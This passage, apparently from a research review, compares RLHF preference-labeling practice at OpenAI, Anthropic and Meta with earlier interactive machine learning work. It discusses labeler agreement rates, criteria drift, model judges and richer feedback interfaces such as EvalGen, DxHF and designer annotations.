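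The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The researchers also recruited a second group without screening and did not train on its labels. Members of that group agreed 77.3 percent of the time. This suggests that the contractors' consistency did not come from the screening, though screening may have improved how they handled sensitive requests. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, all said the instructions were clear and nearly a third found the work repetitive.

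### Labelers who write the requests

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave its labelers more freedom. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), labelers chatted with a model about whatever they liked. The model offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. The researchers told labelers that lying isn't helpful but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" meant. About 20 people on Mechanical Turk produced most of the early data, and the researchers decided which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing.

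The labelers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. The training still worked by the labelers' own standard, since they preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time. But the labelers did not check facts closely and often chose replies with broken web links.

In the last phase, Anthropic's researchers replaced the models in the chat interface roughly every week for about five weeks. That phase produced 22,000 comparisons, about 14 percent of the total.

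Meta made such updates routine. For *Llama 2* (2023), labelers wrote a request, chose the better of two replies from different versions of the model, and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale from negligibly to significantly better. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the model. As with the Atari agents, each new version needed fresh judgments, because the existing reward model quickly became less accurate on the new version's replies.

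Meta used these grades directly in training. The usual penalty for the reward model is −ln p, where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeler's choice. Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two scores before calculating p, and the margin was larger when the labeler saw a bigger difference. If the scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart for longer when a labeler calls a reply significantly better. The finished helpfulness model scored the labeler's choice higher in 81 percent of the "significantly better" cases, but in only 55 percent of the "negligibly better" ones, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Labelers also agreed with one another more often when the replies were clearly different.

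The table compares the projects' agreement rates. Two people guessing at random would agree 25 percent of the time when choosing the best of four and 50 percent when choosing between two. The last column corrects for this chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, so 0 means agreement no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Project | Who agreed | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
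| Ziegler, Reddit summaries (best of four) | Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon (pairs) | Two labelers | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Labeler and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT (treated as pairs) | Two labelers | 73% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic (pairs) | Labeler and researcher | 63% | 0.26 |

After the correction, researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both summary projects, but labelers did much better in the second. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' view that better instructions and closer contact with labelers helped. The comparison is rough because the projects used different texts and people, and because Ziegler and colleagues give the 46 percent figure for pairs of labelers in one place and for a labeler and a researcher in another.

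### What developers disclose now

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) added a step in which labelers could rewrite the reply they had just preferred, so some requests have three ranked replies, with the edited one at the top. The edit shows what would have made the preferred reply better, which a choice between replies does not.

Later publications give less detail. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six series of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers mostly explained what kind of judgments they collected, but said little about how they chose and trained labelers or how labelers' backgrounds might affect the data. In recent documents, they often did not explain at all how they had collected human feedback, which Chalkidis considers a way of hiding the labor involved.

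This makes it hard to tell how far developers have replaced general contractors with experts. They have a clear reason to do so, because someone who can compare two stories about a frog may be unable to judge a proof or a diagnosis. The InstructGPT researchers already told contractors to skip requests they lacked the expertise for, but then the reward model gets no human judgments on the hardest requests.

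The clearer change is that models now supply many of the judgments. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a set of principles and instruct a model to follow them. According to Chalkidis, they then compare the resulting replies with ordinary ones and train on the difference. Developers use a similar method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

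Written criteria matter more when a model does the judging. Stiennon and colleagues gave people a rubric for scoring summaries, which limited the accuracy score to 5 out of 7 if a summary contained any unsupported statement. A labeler who found this unclear could ask about it in the chat room. A model applies its interpretation of the rubric to thousands of replies, and the developer may not notice that it differs from her own.

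*TaP* (2025), which proposes a way to generate preference data automatically, compared human and model judgments on 300 pairs of replies. People agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time. Models agreed with people about 80 to 90 percent of the time, and with one another more than 90 percent of the time. The paper concludes that the models' judgments reliably reflect human preferences.

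The agreement between models is weak support for that conclusion, since models trained in similar ways may share a bias, such as favoring long replies. Their agreement with people is better evidence, but an average can hide rare and serious mistakes. If 15 of the 300 pairs contained a dangerous reply and a model judged all 15 wrongly, it could still agree with people on up to 95 percent of the pairs.

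### The two workflows side by side

| | Interactive machine learning | Labeling for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the goal? | The person who trains the model | The researchers who write the guidelines |
| When does the labeler see an effect? | Within seconds | After a week or more, if at all |
| Who chooses the examples? | Mostly the person, from what she sees the model get wrong | Researchers and customers, and sometimes labelers |
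| Who can revise past labels? | The person, if the program allows it | Mostly the researchers |
| What happens to her reasons? | A few systems use them to change the model | Researchers may read them, but the reward model usually gets only her choice |

Anthropic's labelers came closest to working in an interactive loop. Their choices immediately affected the conversation, but the model was updated only about once a week, so they could not see how their own answers had changed it.

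In an extreme example from Ziegler's project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what labelers liked least. The researchers had asked them to reject sexually explicit text, and soon the model wrote nothing else. The labelers could not stop the training, and the researchers were asleep. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested giving labelers a way to halt a run, like the cord workers pull to stop a Toyota assembly line. A Crayons user would have seen such an error after her first few brushstrokes and stopped painting.

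Labelers have the most control over the choice of examples when they write the requests themselves. Meta's researchers had labelers compare two replies at a time, mainly to collect more varied requests. But unlike Crayons users, who choose examples because they have seen the classifier fail on them, Meta's labelers could not see where the reward model failed.

Labelers' choices could also make the data less useful. To collect examples of harm, Anthropic asked labelers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of its two replies, so conversations became more harmful as they went on. The researchers later thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have labelers pick the better reply.

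The researchers also made most of the corrections the papers describe. Ziegler and colleagues discarded the work of poor labelers. Meta's researchers left out every comparison in which the labeler preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer safer replies. That may have removed careless answers, but it also settled in advance a question the labelers were supposed to answer.

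Language model training differs least from earlier interactive systems in how it handles people's reasons for their judgments, since most of those systems did not accept reasons either. Stiennon's website had space for labelers to explain a decision, and the explanations could help the researchers improve their instructions, but the reward model learned only from which summary the labeler preferred. The Oregon State email programs did let a user's reasons change the classifier directly, with mixed results.

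### Teaching someone else's concept

The most important difference, shown in the first row of the table, is that an end user teaches her own concept and is entitled to change it. When the Wekinator student settled for three beats instead of four, the new goal was as legitimate as the old one. A contractor is applying the researchers' concept, so if she changes her mind about what makes a good summary, they will try to correct her. Structured labeling was designed to support such changes, but the drift check treats them as faults.

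Labelers also have to adapt when researchers change their minds. The InstructGPT researchers revised their instructions throughout the project as they learned what they wanted to measure. They stopped asking whether a reply was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the reply. They also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation therefore measured a somewhat different goal from the one used in training.

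Revising the guidelines does not change the labels already collected, just as when a requester redefines "cat" partway through labeling. Stiennon and colleagues and the Llama 3 project both trained their reward models on all the comparisons available at the time, so any change of standard during collection would have mixed judgments made under the old and new standards.

Model judges could make such changes easier, because a developer who rewrites her principles can have a model judge all the old pairs again. Much like a CueFlik user, she could then try a rule, look at the result and revise it. But she would still have to examine enough of the new judgments to know whether the model had applied her principles as she intended.

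The third person involved is the customer who types a request into a chatbot, and the contractor can only infer from the text what that customer wants. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledge that the contractor's inference may differ from what the customer wants, and that contractors could not see the context of a request. They conclude that they aligned their model with the preferences of their contractors, of the customers whose requests they used, and of themselves, because they wrote the instructions. In the email example, the woman who wants a junk filter fills all three roles.

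### Was it right to give up the fast loop?

The scale of the work is a strong reason to collect judgments in batches. At one minute each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take one person about twelve years of full-time work. A developer therefore needs many labelers, and each label can have only a tiny effect on the model. Updating a large language model after every answer would also be impractical. For the largest InstructGPT model, a computer performing a quadrillion operations per second would have needed 60 days for the final stage of training, whereas Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within three seconds.

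Live collection also created problems. Ziegler and colleagues found that a fault in one part of their system could break the whole run, and that they often discovered poor labeling only after a run had finished. Stiennon's team collected labels in batches, so they had time to check them before training. Kaufmann and colleagues consider RLHF practical only if training does not wait for people and people need not be present all the time.

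Giving up live collection may have made the model worse. Labelers preferred Ziegler's live-trained model to one trained on the same number of judgments, all of the original model's output, for 64 percent of the Reddit posts and 65 percent of the news articles. The researchers warn that this difference could be chance, since they did not repeat the runs. Collecting judgments in weekly batches keeps much of any such benefit, because labelers still judge replies from a recent model.

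Collecting labels in batches does not restore what people learn by seeing the results of their own labels. Ziegler's labelers never had to rely on the summaries they chose, and Anthropic's could choose a reply with a broken link and lose nothing. Someone who wanted the linked page would have found the problem with one click. A faster loop alone would not have fixed this, because a contractor paid to compare replies still doesn't need the page. Even CueFlik's users, who saw every effect of their labels, made their rules worse.

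The researchers did some of this learning themselves. Meta's researchers noticed that the third version of Llama 2 had become worse at rhyming, so they added the best replies from earlier versions to the training data for the next one. The InstructGPT researchers found that their model hedged even on simple questions, and suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. In both cases, the people who set the goal looked at the model's output and worked out what to change, as a Crayons user does, but over weeks instead of seconds. The contractors who had followed the instruction about humility were poorly placed to notice its effect.

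Developers could give labelers better tools without updating the model any faster. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers often treat the feedback interface as an implementation detail, even though it affects data quality. His comparison lists no interactive display for the 2017 clips, the InstructGPT rankings or Anthropic's paired replies. The InstructGPT researchers suggested that labelers could edit replies or write critiques, and called designing such interfaces "an interesting human-computer interaction problem".

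## Which findings did language-model researchers later reach again?

The InstructGPT researchers left the design of better feedback interfaces to others, and several groups have since taken it up. Some of their findings closely resemble what Kulesza, Amershi, Stumpf and their colleagues had reported years before. One way to tell whether such a finding is a rediscovery is to check whether the later paper cites the earlier study, since a citation shows that the later researchers at least knew of it.

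The test can't show whether researchers had merely heard of an earlier finding. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call their system "mixed-initiative" in *Who Validates the Validators?* without citing Horvitz. They probably picked up the term from research that followed his, and findings can spread in the same way.

### Criteria that change during grading

A developer whose product uses a language model can't read every reply, so she writes automatic checks. One might use a few lines of code to count the words, and another might ask a second language model whether the reply is polite. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, which suggests criteria, writes several versions of a check for each one, and asks the developer to mark some replies as good or bad. For each criterion, it keeps the version that agrees best with her marks.

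Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Eight of them checked replies in which GPT-3.5 Turbo listed up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the replies, but they developed those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad reply, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

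Two participants, for example, first rejected any reply that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also twice marked a reply as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. This would have raised the participant's score on a measure of self-agreement, although the marks no longer reflected the participant's opinion.

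Criteria drift is essentially what Kulesza and colleagues had called concept evolution ten years earlier. The April 2024 version of the EvalGen paper does not include their paper among its 59 references, so by the citation test criteria drift is a rediscovery. But Shankar and colleagues knew the field. They cite Dudley and Kristensson's review and three papers co-written by Amershi, one of Kulesza's co-authors. They compare criteria drift to the way teachers revise a grading scheme as they see more of their students' mistakes.

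In Kulesza's experiments, a labeler's idea of "travel" changed while the web pages stayed the same. EvalGen's users were also adapting to the habits of one model, so replacing that model could change their criteria again. The two who relaxed the rule about proper nouns resemble the Wekinator student who settled for three beats. They may have found a more sensible rule, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could do. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, but their 40-minute sessions were too short to test this.

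### Learning from replies or copying them

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* whether such changes are criteria drift or overfitting. A person overfits if her criteria come to describe the replies she happened to see instead of what makes a reply good.

Researchers recruited five dietitians, five math teachers, and ten people who had used a dietitian's or a tutor's services. Each participant wrote criteria for judging replies to three requests, such as one for dietary advice on Crohn's disease. Participants then read three replies to each request, from different language models, and added or revised criteria. Five language models went through the same two steps.

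Some of the changes look like learning. After reading a reply that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion that replies should include neither. The dietitian had presumably disapproved of these diets all along but had not thought to write that down. Other changes look more like copying. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before they saw replies and an average of 1.4 each afterwards. One, for example, asked for a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations. Even this may have been an improvement, because the dietitians' clients had asked for clear formatting from the start.

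Szymanski and colleagues found that the three groups' criteria became more alike after they had read the replies. They explain this as belief updating, in which people who see the same evidence revise their views in the same direction. They also suggest that the replies may have narrowed people's attention, because criteria on some topics became less common. Before reading the replies, for example, the dietitians each wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions, compared with 0.6 afterwards. However, the second figure counts only criteria that people added or revised, so it omits any that the dietitians had already written and left unchanged.

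The design can't distinguish learning from copying, since everyone judged replies from the same three models. Showing two groups of dietitians replies from different models would help. If each group's criteria moved toward the replies it had seen, copying would be the better explanation. The study also had no group that spent the second step thinking further without replies, which might have produced new criteria too.

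The language models' criteria mostly described what the replies contained. Unlike the people, the models did not add criteria about missing or harmful content, and they did not flag the two diets. This matters for developers who let a model write its own grading criteria after reading the replies. Szymanski and colleagues credit the idea of changing criteria to Shankar and colleagues, so readers who rely on their account would date it to 2024 rather than 2014.

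### Letting designers show what is wrong

Stumpf's students wanted to tell an email classifier much more than which folder was right. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar wish among professional designers at Apple, who judged app screens and web pages that a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had coded from short descriptions.

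Each of 21 designers spent ten and a half minutes on each of four methods. The four methods were choosing the better of two screens, writing comments on one screen, drawing boxes and points on a screen with a comment attached to each, and editing the screen in design software.

A reward model normally learns from pairs, so Wu and colleagues turned each kind of designer feedback into pairs of screens. When a designer edited a screen, her version counted as better than the original. When she wrote comments or drew on the screen, a language model rewrote the code as she asked, and the new screen counted as better than the old one. They trained a separate reward model on the pairs from each feedback method, then used each one to train a separate version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

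| Method | Number collected | Time for each | Researchers agreed | Screens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 1,063 | 12 s | 49.2% | Worst of all the models compared |
| Comments | 152 | 1 min 27 s | 57.3% | No clear improvement |
| Drawing with comments | 181 | 1 min 13 s | 63.6% | Best |
| Editing | 64 | 3 min 27 s | 76.1% | Better than before |

The fourth column shows how often members of the research team picked the same screen as the designer without knowing which one the designer had favored. For choices between two screens, they agreed with the designer about as often as they would have by guessing at random.

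The agreement figures favor editing more than they should. Each edited pair contained a screen and a professional's attempt to improve it, so people were likely to agree on which was better. When designers chose between screens, both came from the same model and the researchers had already removed the weakest 24 of every 32, so two competent designers could easily disagree.

The results after training are better evidence, because every model wrote screens for the same descriptions. Drawings on 181 screens were more useful for training than 1,063 choices that took the same total time. The judges did not know which model had produced which screen, but they were again six members of the research team, and each pair of models was compared only about 27 times.

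Stumpf and colleagues at Oregon State estimated in 2007 that existing algorithms could use about half of their students' suggestions. A language model can attempt nearly any suggestion. Yet designers' written comments alone did not clearly improve the generated screens, perhaps because they were often general, such as a complaint about poor information hierarchy. When designers could draw a box around an element, they wrote shorter and more specific comments, such as a request to make that text larger. From the box, the language model could also identify which part of the code to change. As in the email experiments, the benefit depended on how well the program could use the feedback.

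Wu and colleagues do not cite Stumpf or Kulesza, so their finding that people teach better when they can give more than a choice is a rediscovery. They did use other HCI research, taking commenting, sketching and revising from a 2010 paper by Björn Hartmann and colleagues that reviewed how people revise documents, films, games and interfaces. Hartmann also co-wrote EvalGen. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper on Teachable Machine, a website where people train a classifier with a few examples.

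### Making long replies easier to compare

A labeler who compares two long replies has to remember one while she reads the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to make this easier with an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each reply into claims, each containing one piece of information. A sentence about someone who "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter gray. Lines labeled with keywords connect similar claims in the two replies. The labeler can still read the original text.

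In the experiment, 160 people each compared five pairs of replies with this interface and five in the ordinary way. The pairs came from Anthropic's 2022 data, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched the original label. Accuracy was 66.3 percent with the new interface and 61.6 percent without it (p = .029), but comparisons with the new interface took 18 seconds longer on average. The researchers then left out people who had reported complete certainty. Among the remaining 138, the improvement was 6.4 percentage points (p = .006).

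Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how long an ordinary comparison takes. If two replies seem equally likely to be better, an answer that is right 61.6 percent of the time removes about 0.039 bits of uncertainty, and one that is right 66.3 percent of the time removes about 0.078 bits, twice as much. For someone with a fixed amount of labeling time, the extra time is therefore worthwhile if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds. That is likely for these replies, since Shi and colleagues left out any shorter than five sentences.

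The experiment used only ten pairs, however, so it is weak evidence about other conversations. It also measured accuracy against the choices of Anthropic's labelers, who agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63 percent of the time, so some of those choices were probably poor. An interface that helped people notice a false claim could lower their score if the original labeler had missed it.

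Shi and colleagues also simulated labelers before they tested real ones. A language model scored the replies, and the simulated labeler chose between them using the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score multiplied by β. A higher β meant that the labeler picked the better reply more consistently. When β was below 2, every version that used claims beat the version that scored whole replies. They took this as support for the idea that splitting replies into claims helps uncertain people most.

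Part of that advantage may arise because the paper's formula adds up the scores of a reply's claims, although the text calls the result an average. If β is 1 and two replies score 0.7 and 0.5, the labeler picks the better one 55 percent of the time. If the first reply instead has five claims scoring 0.7 each and the second has five scoring 0.5 each, the totals are 3.5 and 2.5, and she picks the better one 73 percent of the time. She would seem more reliable without understanding anything better. The experiment with real people does not have this problem.

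If the model wrongly grays out a warning about mixing two medicines as irrelevant, the labeler may skim over the claim that should decide her choice. Her answer would then partly repeat the model's opinion, much as people's labels may repeat a classifier's prediction if they see it first. Shi and colleagues also say that the interface does not suit judgments about the tone, style or coherence of a whole text.

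They credit the method to J. Scott Armstrong's principle that people judge complex matters more accurately when they judge the parts separately. Their review of earlier interfaces does not mention CueFlik, which showed in 2008 that changing the display can change the quality of what people teach. Here too they reached an older lesson from a different source, though splitting up replies was a new way to apply it.

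*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to CueFlik's overviews, though it uses simulated agents rather than language models. Its interface arranges many examples of an agent's behavior in a circular chart, with similar ones close together. A person explores the chart and picks two groups to compare, and gray lines mark groups that an active learning program suggests as useful. If each group holds five behaviors, one answer can supply up to 25 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons overlap, however, and the InstructGPT researchers had found that treating overlapping comparisons as separate examples led to overfitting.

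The researchers compared three ways of collecting preferences in six simulated environments. Letting people explore and choose the groups produced better agents than ordinary pairs in all six, while using only groups chosen by active learning did so in four. Exploration also beat active learning alone in four, and it needed fewer preferences than active learning to beat ordinary pairs. If exploration and active learning were equally good, one of them would still win at least four of six comparisons fairly often, so this result only weakly supports Suh, Zhu and Amershi's 2016 conclusion that people and computers should share the choice of examples. Exploration's advantage over ordinary pairs is more convincing.

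### Choosing what people should judge

A developer won't mark every reply, so EvalGen also has to choose which ones she should mark. It estimates how likely each reply is to be bad from the checks that the reply fails. Failing a check counts more against a reply when more of the other replies pass it, so failing one that 95 percent pass counts heavily. EvalGen then alternates between giving her the replies that seem most likely to be bad and those that seem least likely.

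Shankar and colleagues compared this rule with three others on 184 replies that they had graded themselves. Using 16 of the grades each time, they measured how well the resulting checks matched all the grades. Random selection gave very uneven results. The three rules that used the estimate did consistently better, but alternating was not consistently the best of them.

CueFlik's designers had also found that showing the two ends of a ranking helped. Shankar and colleagues do not cite that work, although they cite another paper that Fogarty co-wrote. They say they avoided the middle of their ranking because a middling score there does not mean the program is uncertain. In CueFlik, the problem was instead that people corrected uncertain images in ways that misled the program.

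Because the grades already existed, this comparison resembles the active learning experiments with an oracle. The nine practitioners all used the alternating rule, so their sessions don't show whether it saved them any work. They do show that waiting time is a good time to ask questions. EvalGen asked for marks while the practitioners waited for it to write the checks, and let them stop with a button labeled "I'm Tired". Eight of the nine thought this was a good use of the time, though three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind when giving a single mark.

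The Apple study suggests that people can give unreliable answers to subtle questions. Wu and colleagues removed the obviously bad screens so that designers could give more subtle feedback, much as an active learning program would skip the easy cases. The designers' choices predicted the researchers' preferences no better than chance. The study did not test the effect of filtering directly, because no group of designers chose between unfiltered screens, but it is a reason to doubt that savings found with simulated labelers will hold for people.

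### Older findings that did not carry over

Choosing between two screens was the least useful method that Wu and colleagues tried with designers. Earlier research had usually found that people compare things more reliably than they rate them, and screens are easy to view side by side, which suggested that comparison would work well. The study did not include ratings, so comparisons may still be better than scores for this task. But a designer's knowledge is largely about how to repair a screen, and a choice between two flawed screens doesn't capture that.

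Teaching by example also worked less well in one part of EvalGen. Participants had a criterion about hashtags, which EvalGen turned into a check for the "#" character. One participant had meant that the model should ignore anything in a hashtag, so a reply that listed "Nike" from "#Nike" should fail. Marking more replies could not fix this, because the marks only helped EvalGen choose between versions of the check, and all the versions were based on the same misreading of the criterion. With Crayons, a correction changed the classifier itself. The EvalGen participant needed to rewrite the criterion, which might have been quicker than marking another ten replies.

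Unlike the students who got lost among 6,000 words in Kulesza's email program, several of the practitioners wanted to see the code for each check and choose the best version themselves, because they could read ten lines of code faster than they could mark replies. But the practitioners were experienced programmers, and they found checks that relied on a language model harder to trust. The old problem of knowing where to intervene therefore remains for those checks and for people who can't read code.

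### Researchers who connect the two fields

Unlike most of the other papers, Metz and colleagues set out to connect RLHF with HCI. They reviewed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 on how people give feedback to agents and sorted the feedback types along nine dimensions. They describe interactive machine learning as the field that has traditionally studied how to turn what people express into something a model can learn from. They consider the choices between two outputs used for language models a very limited form of feedback. Someone training a household robot, for example, might prefer to show it where the cups go or comment on what it has just done.

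Their paper presents a framework rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much a wider range of feedback would improve a language model. The designers' results support its argument for drawings and edits more than its argument for comments.

Shi, who also led the work on splitting replies into claims, draws instead on information visualization, which studies how to display data. His 2026 paper adapts a scheme from that field to divide a feedback interface into stages, from sampling the model's outputs and displaying them to recording the person's answer. He argues that feedback interfaces deserve more attention from HCI, but his 22 references include none of the HCI systems for interactive machine learning from before 2017.

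The omission hides some close resemblances. Shi describes a 2022 system that plots an agent's situations as dots, so that a person can draw loops around those of similar value and rank the loops. The Waikato group's tool from 2000 also had people draw shapes around clusters of dots, to build a decision tree. The earlier work found that such plots are least useful when the answer depends on many features at once. That could be worth testing on the newer system, whose plot reduces many features to two dimensions.

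### What the neglect cost

EvalGen overlooked concept evolution, which caused clear but modest problems for its users. A participant who discovered a new criterion while grading had to wait for the program to finish, move past its report, and start again before she could add it. She also had nowhere to put a reply she was unsure about, because the only grading buttons were "good" and "bad". Structured labeling had solved a similar problem in 2014 with a "could be" category and groups that a person could relabel in one step. Shankar and colleagues might have built something like it if they had started from the 2014 paper, though part of their aim was to discover what users needed.

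It is harder to tell whether the large labeling projects suffered from not using the earlier research. Research on ambiguous instructions could have warned Ziegler's team that labelers might have a different idea of a good summary, but Stiennon's team didn't need that research to remedy the problem through closer contact with labelers. The drift check Stiennon's team used could only detect that a labeler's judgments had changed, so they would have had to ask her whether she had a good reason.

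Neglecting the research on people's reasons probably did little harm in 2017, when a reward model for video games learned from short clips and nothing available could reliably turn a sentence about a clip into better training data. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, so developers who still collect only choices may now be losing more. The designers produced 181 annotated screens in the time it took them to make 1,063 choices, and the screens trained the better model. Someone who labels short factual replies may gain nothing from drawing on them, but the older research offered a good reason to try it with work that experts normally criticize by pointing at it.

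Developers lost little by ignoring active learning. Their own early tests found no reliable benefit, and earlier work on interactive systems had already given reasons to expect this. The evidence is still too thin to say whether they lost more by ignoring research on how to display long replies. If the gain of almost five points, measured on ten pairs of replies, holds up on more pairs, developers who have collected over a million comparisons in plain text have a good deal of avoidable noise in their data.
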